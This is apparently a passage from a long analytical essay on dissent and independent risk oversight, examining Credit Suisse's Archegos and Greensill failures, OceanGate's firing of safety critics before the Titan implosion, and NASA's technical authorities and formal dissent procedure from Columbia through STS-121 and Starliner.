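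The committee's papers gave a crash exposure of $921 million at the end of August, compared with $9.7 million in revenue from Archegos so far that year. Even so, the committee only told the credit risk managers to report any changes and agreed to return to Archegos at "a future meeting", which took place more than five months later. Members told the lawyers that they generally did not focus on clients outside their own part of the bank, and one said the committee had no "teeth". The two co-heads of Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos, were not members and were not invited.

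Three days after the meeting, the analyst asked on his team's behalf for a British subsidiary to temporarily accept more exposure to Archegos. He described Archegos as cooperative and warned that a sudden increase in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". Prendergast's "yes men" model would predict this sort of change once senior people had shown their views. But his superiors were copied in on the request, and he may also have accepted the gradual approach that the committee had just heard about.

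The subsidiary's chief credit officer supported the request and passed it for approval to the subsidiary's chief risk officer, who also co-chaired the committee as chief risk officer of the investment bank. He approved the request, then an extension, and in February 2021 the exception that raised the limit on potential exposure. Because he was involved in the subsidiary's limit, the committee and the sign-off for unusual limits, errors in these seemingly separate safeguards were likely to be correlated. He was also fairly new, having joined the bank in May 2020.

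In February 2021 software engineers told the head of Prime Services Risk that Archegos would owe another $3 billion in margin if the bank applied the rules it already used for Archegos's ordinary share purchases. The lawyers found no evidence that he passed this figure to the credit risk managers. He asked for a less strict set of rules, under which Archegos would owe about $1.3 billion more. The credit risk managers had meanwhile suggested demanding $1 billion, but the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The business instead asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million, mostly from money that Archegos already kept at the bank.

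The analyst was by now worried that Archegos held the same shares through other banks and might have to sell if those banks raised their margins too. He told his superiors, who recommended another committee discussion. On 8 March the committee learned that Archegos had positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client of its kind. The committee decided to change the margin rules within a couple of weeks, or else to ask for $250 million, a twelfth of the engineers' figure.

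Archegos ignored the new rules and withdrew $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both risk teams. The following week its largest holdings fell sharply. On 24 March it told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's margin calls. That evening the bank informed Warner and the investment bank's chief executive, neither of whom could recall having heard of Archegos before. Archegos defaulted two days later. Credit Suisse's loss was more than 340 times the revenue of about $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

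In its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021), the bank said that its board and executives fully shared the lawyers' concerns. According to Fortune (2021), it disciplined nearly two dozen employees, dismissing nine, and cancelled or reclaimed $70 million in bonuses. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, announced in *Archegos* (2023) that the bank had seriously and systematically violated financial market law, and that FINMA had opened proceedings against one former manager.

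### Greensill's bridging loan

The Greensill funds bought claims on companies that had not yet paid for goods. Credit Suisse told investors that the risk was low, but Greensill's own firm chose the claims and arranged the insurance. Over time it also sold the funds claims based on business that companies only expected to do.

Greensill planned to list his company on the stock market and needed a bridging loan first. The risk manager responsible found several risks in the company's business model and recommended refusing the loan. According to FINMA (2023), a senior manager overruled him.

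FINMA did not name the senior manager or say which part of the bank this person worked in. A business executive would at least have known what the risk function thought, but a superior within that function could have changed the official advice itself, as the chemical company's safety officer could. FINMA's findings also do not show that Warner was involved.

FINMA's other findings show more about how the bank handled warnings. Another fund provider that worked with Greensill closed a fund in 2018, which led to questions inside Credit Suisse. Journalists repeatedly took information to its executive board, and FINMA asked questions too. The bank had the employees responsible for the Greensill relationship answer these questions. It also repeatedly asked Lex Greensill himself and relied on his answers. As a result, it told FINMA some things that were false or too positive. Its executives were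 hearing about Greensill from people who wanted to keep him as a client. A separate compliance chief would not have changed that unless someone had sent the questions elsewhere.

FINMA ordered the bank's executive board to review its roughly 500 most important business relationships regularly and to record the responsibilities of about 600 senior managers. It also opened proceedings against four former managers. These measures should make it easier to identify who overruled a recommendation, but they do not guarantee that the board hears about it beforehand. In a reply quoted by WealthBriefingAsia, the bank welcomed the end of the case and said that FINMA had reinforced many findings of the board's own review.

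### How much the merger explains

The merger of risk and compliance probably explains little about the Archegos losses. Before it took effect on 1 August 2020, the bank had already cut the margins, put a salesperson in charge of Prime Services Risk and begun to tolerate large breaches. After the merger, staff did not pass the warnings beyond the investment bank, and they stayed well below Warner's level. Two separate officers would have been no more likely to receive them. The executive summary of Credit Suisse's report attributes the losses to failures to act, to challenge, to invest, to maintain sound risk systems and to learn from Malachite, and does not mention the merger.

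Having separate heads for risk and compliance had not helped much earlier. Hwang's previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and Hong Kong had barred him from trading there for four years. In 2018, under that arrangement, compliance staff raised concerns about keeping him as a client but dropped them without a deep review.

The loss of experienced staff explains more. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. Between January 2017 and January 2021, the American part of Prime Services Risk shrank only from nine people to eight, but it went from two managing directors and three vice-presidents to one of each, and two junior associates joined. Its analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients.

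Overwork also made breaches seem normal. In October 2020 internal audit counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits across the bank's trading business. Those caused by market movements had been open for 100 days on average. Archegos's breaches were much larger than most clients could have caused, but the staff responsible for them had hundreds of others to review. Internal audit gave credit risk management a C-minus, and the bank was still acting on the audit's findings when Archegos defaulted.

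Staff shortages cannot explain everything. By March 2021 the bank had moved only four clients to the margin system that adjusted automatically to risk. In the 90 days after Archegos defaulted, it moved 195. The bank could evidently have moved clients much faster, but until the default it had been more afraid of losing them. The risk managers' October request shows that this commercial pressure affected them too.

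One argument against the merger is that Warner took on a second large function just as Archegos's breaches became constant. An officer with less to do might have asked for a list of the worst ones. Under the bank's rules, they did not go to her automatically. Crash-scenario breaches above $125 million went to the investment bank's chief risk officer, and only those above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. Even the $921 million reported for August 2020 was below the higher threshold.

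Information about risk may have had other ways to reach senior leaders. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, said that American rules for swap dealers require the board or chief executive of the unit concerned to review quarterly risk reports. It criticised the lawyers for not discussing who reviewed them at Credit Suisse.

### Evidence in favour of a powerful risk officer

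The best evidence against dispersing authority over risk comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied just over 70 large, listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

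Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis performed better during it and had fewer bad loans. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their share prices fell less on average on the worst days of the year. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next. This suggests that weakening the chief risk officer to give others more say could be a serious mistake.

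The study used statistical methods to try to rule out other explanations, but it could not randomly assign strong risk officers to banks. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the pay would be partly a sign of caution rather than its cause. The sample included only large American companies, and the results are averages, so individual companies may differ.

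More importantly for Credit Suisse, the index measures the risk officer's standing, not whether subordinates' warnings reach that officer. Warner sat on the executive board, so Credit Suisse would have scored well on that part of the index, yet she did not hear about Archegos until two days before it defaulted. The index also does not distinguish an officer who runs only risk from one who also runs compliance. The findings are a good reason to give a risk officer power over the business, but not to make that officer the only source of advice. A bank can have a powerful risk officer and still let the analyst's warning go directly to the board.

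### Effective challenge and the end of SR 11-7

American bank supervisors had a name for what was missing. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the mathematical models that banks use. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. SR 11-7 said that this depends on three things:

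- **Incentives.** Critics should be separate from the people who build the model, and pay and culture should reward them for criticising it.
- **Competence.** They need the technical knowledge to understand what they are criticising.
- **Influence.** They need enough authority, standing and support from senior management to make sure that something changes.

The guidance was about models, so it applied directly to the calculation of potential exposure but not to the decision to keep Archegos as a client. The same test is still useful for examining that decision. The credit risk analyst was competent and worked outside the business, but had too little influence to raise the margins. The head of Prime Services Risk had that influence, but he had no background in risk and had spent years selling to clients, including this one. The senior committee had both influence and expertise among its members,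 but they had little incentive to press a colleague about a client that was not their own.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's version. The idea of independent challenge seems to have survived, since a summary of the FDIC's matching letter, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists "effective independent challenge" among the things the new text emphasises. But the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

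## OceanGate: dismissing the employee who would not approve the submersible

The analyst's warning about Archegos stalled several levels below the top of Credit Suisse, but a safety warning at OceanGate reached the chief executive. OceanGate was a small company in Everett, Washington, that took paying customers to the deep sea. The day after an employee submitted the warning, the chief executive discussed it with him, and the company fired him four days later.

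OceanGate's submersible, the Titan, imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive and pilot. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable. Some of its evidence comes from former employees whom the company had fired, and Rush was not alive to respond. But for the events of January 2018, the investigators also had a recording that Rush made himself.

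### Lochridge's inspection

David Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations from 2016 to 2018. His public testimony is on the US Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page. He had more than 25 years' experience as a submersible pilot, commercial diver and operator of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At OceanGate he was also chief pilot and was responsible for the safety of crew and clients. A separate director of engineering was in charge of building the Titan, then called Cyclops II. The two departments barely spoke, and Lochridge said the engineers often withheld information from his team.

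Deep-diving submersibles traditionally have spherical hulls, which hold about three people. Rush wanted room for five, so the Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Between December 2015 and July 2016, OceanGate tested four one-third-scale models in a pressure chamber at the University of Washington. All four failed before reaching the pressure found at 4,500 metres, the company's target. The end caps seem to have given way first in at least three of the tests, so the strength of the cylinder itself remained uncertain. The director of engineering proposed another model with titanium ends, costing $100,000 to $150,000, but did not get it.

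Lochridge began a quality inspection in December 2017, when the engineers were about to hand the submersible over to his department. His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wrote that nobody should use the submersible in the coming trials until the company had dealt with them.

Lochridge's main disagreement with Rush was about the hull. Rush planned to test it at the depth of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres, with himself and others inside. Lochridge wanted more testing first. He later told investigators that a hull should pass rigorous pressure tests before anyone dives in it, and that manufacturers such as Triton Submarines test the hull before they build the rest of the vessel.

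On 19 January Lochridge met Rush for just over two hours, along with the director of engineering, the chief operating officer and someone from human resources. Rush agreed that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to detail and safety, but said that Lochridge's views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Rush said that he would not force anyone to join his "religion" and warned Lochridge that he would probably lose his job.

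OceanGate fired him on 23 January. The termination letter said that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull, and that "the only option was termination of your employment". OceanGate put the disagreement in writing, whereas employers often give some other reason for firing a critic, which makes retaliation hard to prove. The company never formally responded to the inspection report.

### The complaint to the labour regulator

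On 6 February Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He relied on the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against seamen who report breaches of maritime safety law. In June OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA.

The OSHA investigator thought the lawsuit was "a big red flag". Most American states have laws against suits meant to intimidate people who complain to the government, but Washington's supreme court had struck down its law in 2015, and the legislature did not replace it until 2021. The investigator had a large backlog. He collected evidence from both sides but never began the investigation itself. On 13 December 2018 Lochridge withdrew the complaint. He said he and his wife simply wanted the ordeal to end.

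OSHA had meanwhile tried to alert the US Coast Guard, which could have looked at the submersible as well as the dismissal. On 26 February the investigator emailed an officer who had handled such cases before, but a forensic search after the accident found that the message had never arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity and thinks that early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic plans. That is plausible, but Rush had already shown that he could avoid the rules.

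### The industry's letter

Specialists outside the company were worried too. Several had objected to the carbon-fibre hull in 2017, when OceanGate presented its plans at a meeting of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association. At a conference in February 2018 some of them decided to act, and more than 20 people signed a letter to Rush. They urged him to follow established industry practice and warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe.

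The society's board decided that its by-laws did not allow it to send the letter, but Rush received a draft. He called the chairman of the society's committee on manned submersibles to complain and said he was leaving the society. The chairman replied that Rush was not a member because he had never paid to join.

Rush could not fire the signatories, who did not work for him, but they had no power over him and their letter did not stop the dives. OceanGate did lower the empty Titan to 4,000 metres in June 2018, before anyone took it deep, which met part of Lochridge's objection. The director of engineering studied strain readings of how the hull deformed under pressure on two shallower dives that month. He found that the sensors were working but that several anomalies needed investigation.

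### Internal challenge after 2018

The director of engineering, who by Lochridge's account had often met his warnings with hostility, was the next to refuse. In the spring of 2019, he told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and that he would not approve that summer's Titanic expedition. An outside submersible owner had also warned Rush after hearing noises like gunshots on a dive to 3,760 metres in April. He thought they came from a flaw in one part of the hull. When he asked what result would make OceanGate stop, Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data.

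The refusal led Rush to schedule more test dives, and on 29 May a pilot inspecting the Titan before a dive found a crack more than a metre long in the carbon fibre. OceanGate cancelled the expedition and eventually scrapped the hull, but told its customers that the problem was the support ship's compliance with Canadian law.

Rush then fired the director of engineering, who later gave two explanations. He said that his refusal had angered Rush, and also that two board members had complained that the company should have known about the hull, and Rush had told him that he, the director, would take the blame. Both explanations come from the man who was fired, so they are weaker evidence than the recording and letter in Lochridge's case. Within 18 months of Lochridge's report, the two senior employees who had refused to approve the first hull had lost their jobs.

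OceanGate built a second hull and began taking customers to the Titanic in 2021. A mission director nominally had the authority to cancel any dive. That July, during a dive to the wreck, the motors that released the Titan's weights failed, and the mission director repeatedly ordered the release of the whole weight tray so that the submersible could surface. Rush overruled the order because there was no spare tray. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours, until the emergency weights came loose by themselves. The crew eventually dropped some weights without losing the tray.

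The most important warning came on 15 July 2022, when people aboard the Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive. The strain readings changed afterwards, and the US Coast Guard suspects that layers of the hull had begun to separate. OceanGate had the data but plotted strain against time, which hid the change. Plotting it against depth would have shown that the hull had begun to respond differently to the same pressure.

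A contractor raised the passengers' worries about the bang, along with her own about the navigation system. One of OceanGate's directors told her she had a bad attitude and said, "we're innovative and we're cowboys". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

OceanGate's last director of engineering testified that he left in early 2023 because the company was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him. The US Coast Guard believes that Rush left the post vacant so that nobody could block the 2023 expedition. Lack of money may also explain the vacancy, since OceanGate was asking staff to go without pay and Rush had lent the company $1.85 million the previous year. Whatever the reason, OceanGate no longer had a senior engineer to examine the readings or refuse to approve the hull.

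The US Coast Guard lists eight primary causes of the disaster, one of which is that OceanGate used dismissals of senior staff and "the looming threat of being fired" to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Two of the four ways to lose a dissent reinforced each other here, because removing one critic led the others to keep quiet.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which ran a parallel investigation, put more weight on engineering. Its *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticises how OceanGate designed the vessel and analysed the monitoring data. According to ABC News' *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report* (2025), the agency found that the hull contained multiple anomalies and was not strong or durable enough. These findings are compatible with the Coast Guard's, because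 firing people makes it less likely that anyone will notice a weak hull and stop the next dive. The Maritime Executive reported that both agencies thought OceanGate could have caught the flaws internally.

### Nobody else had to hear the objection

Lochridge was assessing a vessel that his boss, Rush, had conceived, was promoting and intended to pilot. Rush could end their disagreement by firing him. Lochridge's objection could then have an effect only if someone outside Rush's control received it and had the power to act on it.

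OceanGate's board had that power under the company's by-laws. It met regularly and had six members at the time of the accident, but Rush controlled most of the information that reached it. One member was a retired Coast Guard admiral whom the company had presented as a source of regulatory expertise. He told investigators that he had none, and he could not recall a director ever disagreeing at a meeting. Another director had designed the hardware that monitored the hull, so he would have been partly judging his own work. If the remark about the two angry board members is accurate, some directors cared about the hull's condition, but it had already cracked by then.

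A classification society could have provided a second assessment by checking the Titan's design and construction against published standards, a process known as classing. OceanGate's first submersible, the Antipodes, had been classed, but the Titan never was. Rush said that such societies held back innovation. In 2019, OceanGate asked the authorities in the Bahamas about registering the Titan there, but never contacted them again after they explained that it would need to be classed.

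American law required a Coast Guard certificate for any submersible with even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", charged them up to $250,000 and took them to international waters. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush in 2017 that this would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him. Regulators had the legal authority to inspect the Titan, but OceanGate never applied for a certificate, and no routine check brought the submersible to their attention. OSHA received Lochridge's complaint, but its task was to decide whether OceanGate had retaliated against him, not whether the hull was safe.

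The US Coast Guard argues that a director of safety could have made accidents much less likely. OceanGate's manual called for one, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. The argument is unconvincing unless the director could have taken concerns to someone with authority over Rush. Lochridge was already responsible for the safety of everyone on board, and OceanGate dismissed him five days after he submitted his report.

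Other proposals address this weakness better. The US Coast Guard recommends requiring almost every American submersible that carries anyone besides its owner to meet a recognised classification society's standards. It also wants an agreement with OSHA on how to intervene urgently while a complaint is pending. OSHA now sends reports of seamen's complaints to a shared Coast Guard inbox monitored by duty staff, so a warning no longer depends on one officer's email address. According to gCaptain, the NTSB wants the international guidelines for passenger submersibles to become mandatory.

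### How often such warnings are right

The OceanGate case shows how easily a company can remove a lone assessor, but it is not evidence of how often such assessors are right. Investigators examined Lochridge's dismissal because five people died, and there are no public hearings when a company fires an overcautious employee and never has an accident.

Even at OceanGate, the answer would have depended on when the question was asked. On 12 December 2018, the day before Lochridge withdrew his complaint, Rush took the Titan alone to 3,939 metres. OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The crack appeared less than six months later. Rush and his passengers died in the second hull, which Lochridge never inspected and which had already reached the Titanic's depth 13 times.

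Those successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. If a hull had, for illustration, a constant 1 in 20 chance of failing on each deep dive, it would have about a 51 percent chance (0.95¹³) of surviving 13 dives. In practice, the risk would rise as damage built up. A dangerously weak hull could easily have produced the same record, so Rush had little reason to treat it as proof that his critics were wrong.

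Measuring how often cautious assessors are right would require records of many objections, including those that companies rejected without having an accident. OceanGate's maintenance records mention 12 incident reports, but the company could not find any of them for the investigators.

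## NASA: separate technical authorities and recorded dissent

NASA kept much better records of its disagreements than OceanGate did. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, investigators could follow the engineers' worries through their emails. The investigators' findings led NASA to separate its technical checks from its programmes and to create a formal procedure for dissent.

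### The missing pictures of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Launch film showed the strike but not the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The investigators' account, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, lists three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to find the damage.

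The engineer who led the review of the launch film made the first request for pictures the day after launch. On 21 January a contractor's manager made another, and so did Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who was helping lead the team assessing the debris strike. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort to get them. She had asked colleagues whether anyone required the pictures, but had not asked the debris team. Rocha had sent his request through his engineering superiors rather than the mission's own channels, which made it look less urgent.

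Managers wanted the debris team to show that it needed pictures, but the team could not show how bad the damage was without them. NASA engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe, but these engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He never sent it to management, and he told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

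Hal Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the investigation, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting the National Imagery and Mapping Agency's offer of images. Furniss reported for FlightGlobal that nobody knows whether the images would have changed the outcome for the crew.

NASA had safety staff who could have taken up Rocha's request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they attended the management team's meetings but were passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for their budget and could not carry out their own detailed analyses, so the programme's engineers nearly always knew more than they did. Their errors were therefore likely to correlate with the programme's. Warwick, also writing for FlightGlobal, reported that Gehman called the organisational cause of the accident "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

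### Minority opinions in the Navy's reactor programme

The Board compared NASA with other organisations that manage dangerous technology, including Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors in the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Naval Reactors' leaders encouraged minority opinions and bad news, and when nobody offered a minority opinion, they insisted that management examine the question critically itself. The Board's interviews suggested that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy, even though staff could report safety concerns anonymously.

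The Navy's practice helps with the chemical company's problem of not knowing whether a report without objections had left any out. A manager at Naval Reactors was supposed to look harder when there were no objections. Managers can do this half-heartedly, but it does not depend on a junior engineer being brave.

It is hard to know how much the practice contributed to safety. Naval Reactors had operated for decades without a reactor accident, but it also trained its people rigorously and enforced strict technical standards. Its example suggests that concentrated authority does not always silence dissent, since it was highly centralised, with one admiral in charge for eight years at a time. A powerful officer who seeks disagreement may hear more of it than a committee that waits for people to raise it.

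### Engineering, safety and medical authorities

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent technical engineering authority at NASA, because the Board did not think encouragement would be enough. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to depart from a requirement). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an on-time launch. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

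NASA changed its governance in 2005. NASA (2013) traced both its technical authorities and its protection of dissent to the Board's report. A technical authority is an engineering, safety or medical line of approval that NASA funds and manages separately from the programme it checks. The chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer head these three lines respectively. They get their power from the Administrator, who runs NASA, and delegate some of it to named people at NASA's research and flight centres.

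Under NASA's requirements for space flight programmes, a programme needs the formal agreement of the responsible technical authorities, not just their advice, to accept a remaining risk to safety or mission success. If the risk is to people, those people or their spokesperson must also consent, along with their supervisors, and the programme manager must formally accept the risk. The programme manager remains responsible for safety.

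NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present the arrangement as carrying out the Board's recommendation, but NASA's technical authorities are less independent than the Board recommended. The Board wanted them to have no connection to cost or schedule, whereas NASA expects them to help programmes balance safety against both. A programme's manager has to agree to the appointment of its engineering authority. Each centre's director holds technical authority but also provides the staff and facilities that programmes need to stay on schedule. Separate funding protects an engineer more from an annoyed programme manager than from a centre director who hopes to win the next project.

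Most engineers hold no technical authority, but they can take a concern to the programme manager, their centre's engineering management or the programme's chief engineer. They therefore do not depend on one officer to pass it on.

### From disagreement to the Administrator

NASA sets out its procedure for formal dissent in its governance handbook, NASA (2020), which it last amended in December 2023, and in an interim directive that took effect in December 2024. Both are past their printed expiry dates. NASA's list of directives gives 30 June 2025 for the handbook, and NASA extended the interim directive to 31 January 2026 while it waited to approve a new version. Together they describe these steps:

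1. A team member who has assessed a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent is for a disagreement that the person considers important enough for higher management to review promptly.
2. The dissenter asks specifically for NASA to record the dissent and resolve it through the procedure. The dissenter must give a clear and sound rationale.
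3. If there is time, the two sides write a document together. It contains the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and effects, and their recommendations. A representative of each side approves it, and other affected parties concur.
4. The two sides present the document to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.
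5. Management puts its decision in writing, sends it to the dissenter and the notified managers, and keeps it in the programme's records. A manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers higher up.
6. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level.

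The threshold for using NASA's dissent procedure is deliberately high. Early training slides, titled *Dissenting Opinion Process*, gave "I can live with it" as a sign that a disagreement did not qualify. NASA renamed the procedure "formal dissent" in 2020 and, in a 2023 presentation titled *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, made the technical authorities responsible for guiding dissents through it.

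Having both sides write the document together is the best part of the design, because it stops a superior from leaving the dissent out of a summary. The dissenter's side has to approve the wording, and managers two levels above the decision learn that a dispute exists. Agreeing on the facts first may also show that the two sides disagree only about how much risk to accept.

The procedure could have helped Rocha by letting him demand a joint presentation to Ham's superiors without going behind anyone's back, and the urgent version would have suited a flight that lasted only 16 days. But he would still have had to start the procedure, because NASA, like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own procedure for differing opinions, can protect a dissent only after someone raises it. A programme manager may also "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, provided the next level of management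 knows. That is sensible for building a part that NASA can later scrap, but not for a launch.

Staff also need to trust the procedure. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim Administrator a public letter of "formal dissent" in which they warned of fear silencing employees, FLYING reported. They objected to White House policies rather than a decision about a particular flight, so the letter is weak evidence of how NASA handles technical disagreements, but it suggests that some employees thought a public letter would work better than internal channels.

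### STS-121: two officials vote no-go

The best-documented test of the new arrangement came in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready for STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. Foam was again the concern, this time from the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps, pieces of insulation that keep ice off the brackets holding pipes and cables.

Many engineers wanted to classify the hazard as "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, explained this as meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the programme's remaining 17 flights. Suppose "probable" means a 50 percent chance and each flight carries the same risk p. Then

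1 − (1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.5,

which makes p about 4 percent. An engineer thinking about the whole programme could call the risk unacceptable, while a manager thinking about the next flight could point to a 96 percent chance that nothing would happen.

Replacing the ramps was not clearly an improvement either. In a wind tunnel test, a large chunk of a redesigned ramp blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam, according to Spaceflight Now. Engineers believed the old ramps would not shed pieces heavier than 0.2 pounds (about 90 grams), but they could not prove it. Senior managers sent Discovery's tank to Florida with the old ramps.

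The flight readiness review ended on 17 June. Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety and mission assurance, both voted to delay the launch until NASA had redesigned the ramps. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable. Senior managers had to sign a certificate that included the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". O'Connor and Scolese signed it but crossed those words out and wrote that they were "no go" because of the risk of losing the shuttle.

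Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. He did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating, according to Harwood's *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (2006). He also argued at a press briefing after the review that a delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights, according to the transcript in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and still had to finish building the International Space Station. Griffin was therefore using schedule pressure as a safety argument, which was reasonable if the later flights really would have been more dangerous.

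This was an override, but neither official appealed. Spaceflight Now reported that Scolese wrote on the certificate that he would not appeal "for this mission" because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station. NASA was preparing a second shuttle that could fetch them. Scolese said in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* that he and O'Connor saw a risk to the vehicle, not the crew. Appealing also had little point, because the final appeal would have gone to Griffin.

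The record did not stop the launch, but it showed what the two men thought and who had accepted the risk. Their later public statement could have blurred this. In NASA (2006), released on 19 June, they said the crew could return safely and the ramps needed a redesign. Harwood reported that day that they did not oppose the launch. After they spoke to reporters, Spaceflight Now wrote that they had opposed it but accepted Griffin's decision. It also noted that no shuttle had previously flown with a system NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* described the crossed-out words on the certificate, which NASA had made public, so anyone unsure what the two officials meant could read them.

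Their objection also concerned a narrower risk than it would have in 2003, because NASA had prepared a refuge and a rescue for the crew. O'Connor and Scolese could accept being overruled about the vehicle without believing that NASA was gambling with the crew's lives. Without the refuge, their decision not to appeal would have been much harder to defend.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely 13 days later. This outcome did not prove Griffin right, because at a risk of 4 percent per flight, O'Connor and Scolese should also have expected a safe return.

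### Starliner and the wish for a second spacecraft

Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024, on its first crewed test flight. Several thrusters failed on the way. NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days, but the capsule stayed in space for 93 days while engineers investigated. NASA then brought it back empty. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, according to NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

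NASA made the cautious choice in the end, but the investigation it commissioned in February 2025 harshly criticised how it had run the programme. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, released the 311-page report on 19 February 2026. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* reported that he told staff "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware" but decision-making and leadership. NASA put the flight in the same mishap category as the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026).

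The investigators found that NASA's desire to have two companies able to carry crews sometimes overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems, Aerospace America reported. This pressure was subtler than pressure to meet a launch date because having a second company is itself a safety measure. Without one, NASA would have no American alternative if SpaceX's capsule had to stop flying. Managers who played down a thruster problem could therefore believe they were making human spaceflight safer. Formal dissent works best against a specific decision and is harder to use against a goal that nearly everyone shares and that influences many small decisions.

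The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA, also faulted the agency for not formally declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call" while Starliner was at the station. The panel's Charles Precourt said this left it unclear for a long time who was responsible for the risk and who had the authority to decide (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Many employees believed that their only objective was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

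The dissent procedure assumes that someone has made a decision and that two levels of management sit above it, so an engineer who does not know who will decide cannot easily tell whom to disagree with or where to appeal. Declaring a mishap would also have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. An independent safety line is less useful if the people running the mission can avoid the declaration that would involve it.

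Michael Roberto is a management scholar who studied the Columbia accident with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalled that NASA's culture in 2003 had made it difficult for technical experts to dissent and share bad news, and he thought many of the same challenges had contributed to Starliner's problems. He wrote this the day after the report's release, so it was a first impression, but it fits the investigators' finding about NASA's wish for a second company.

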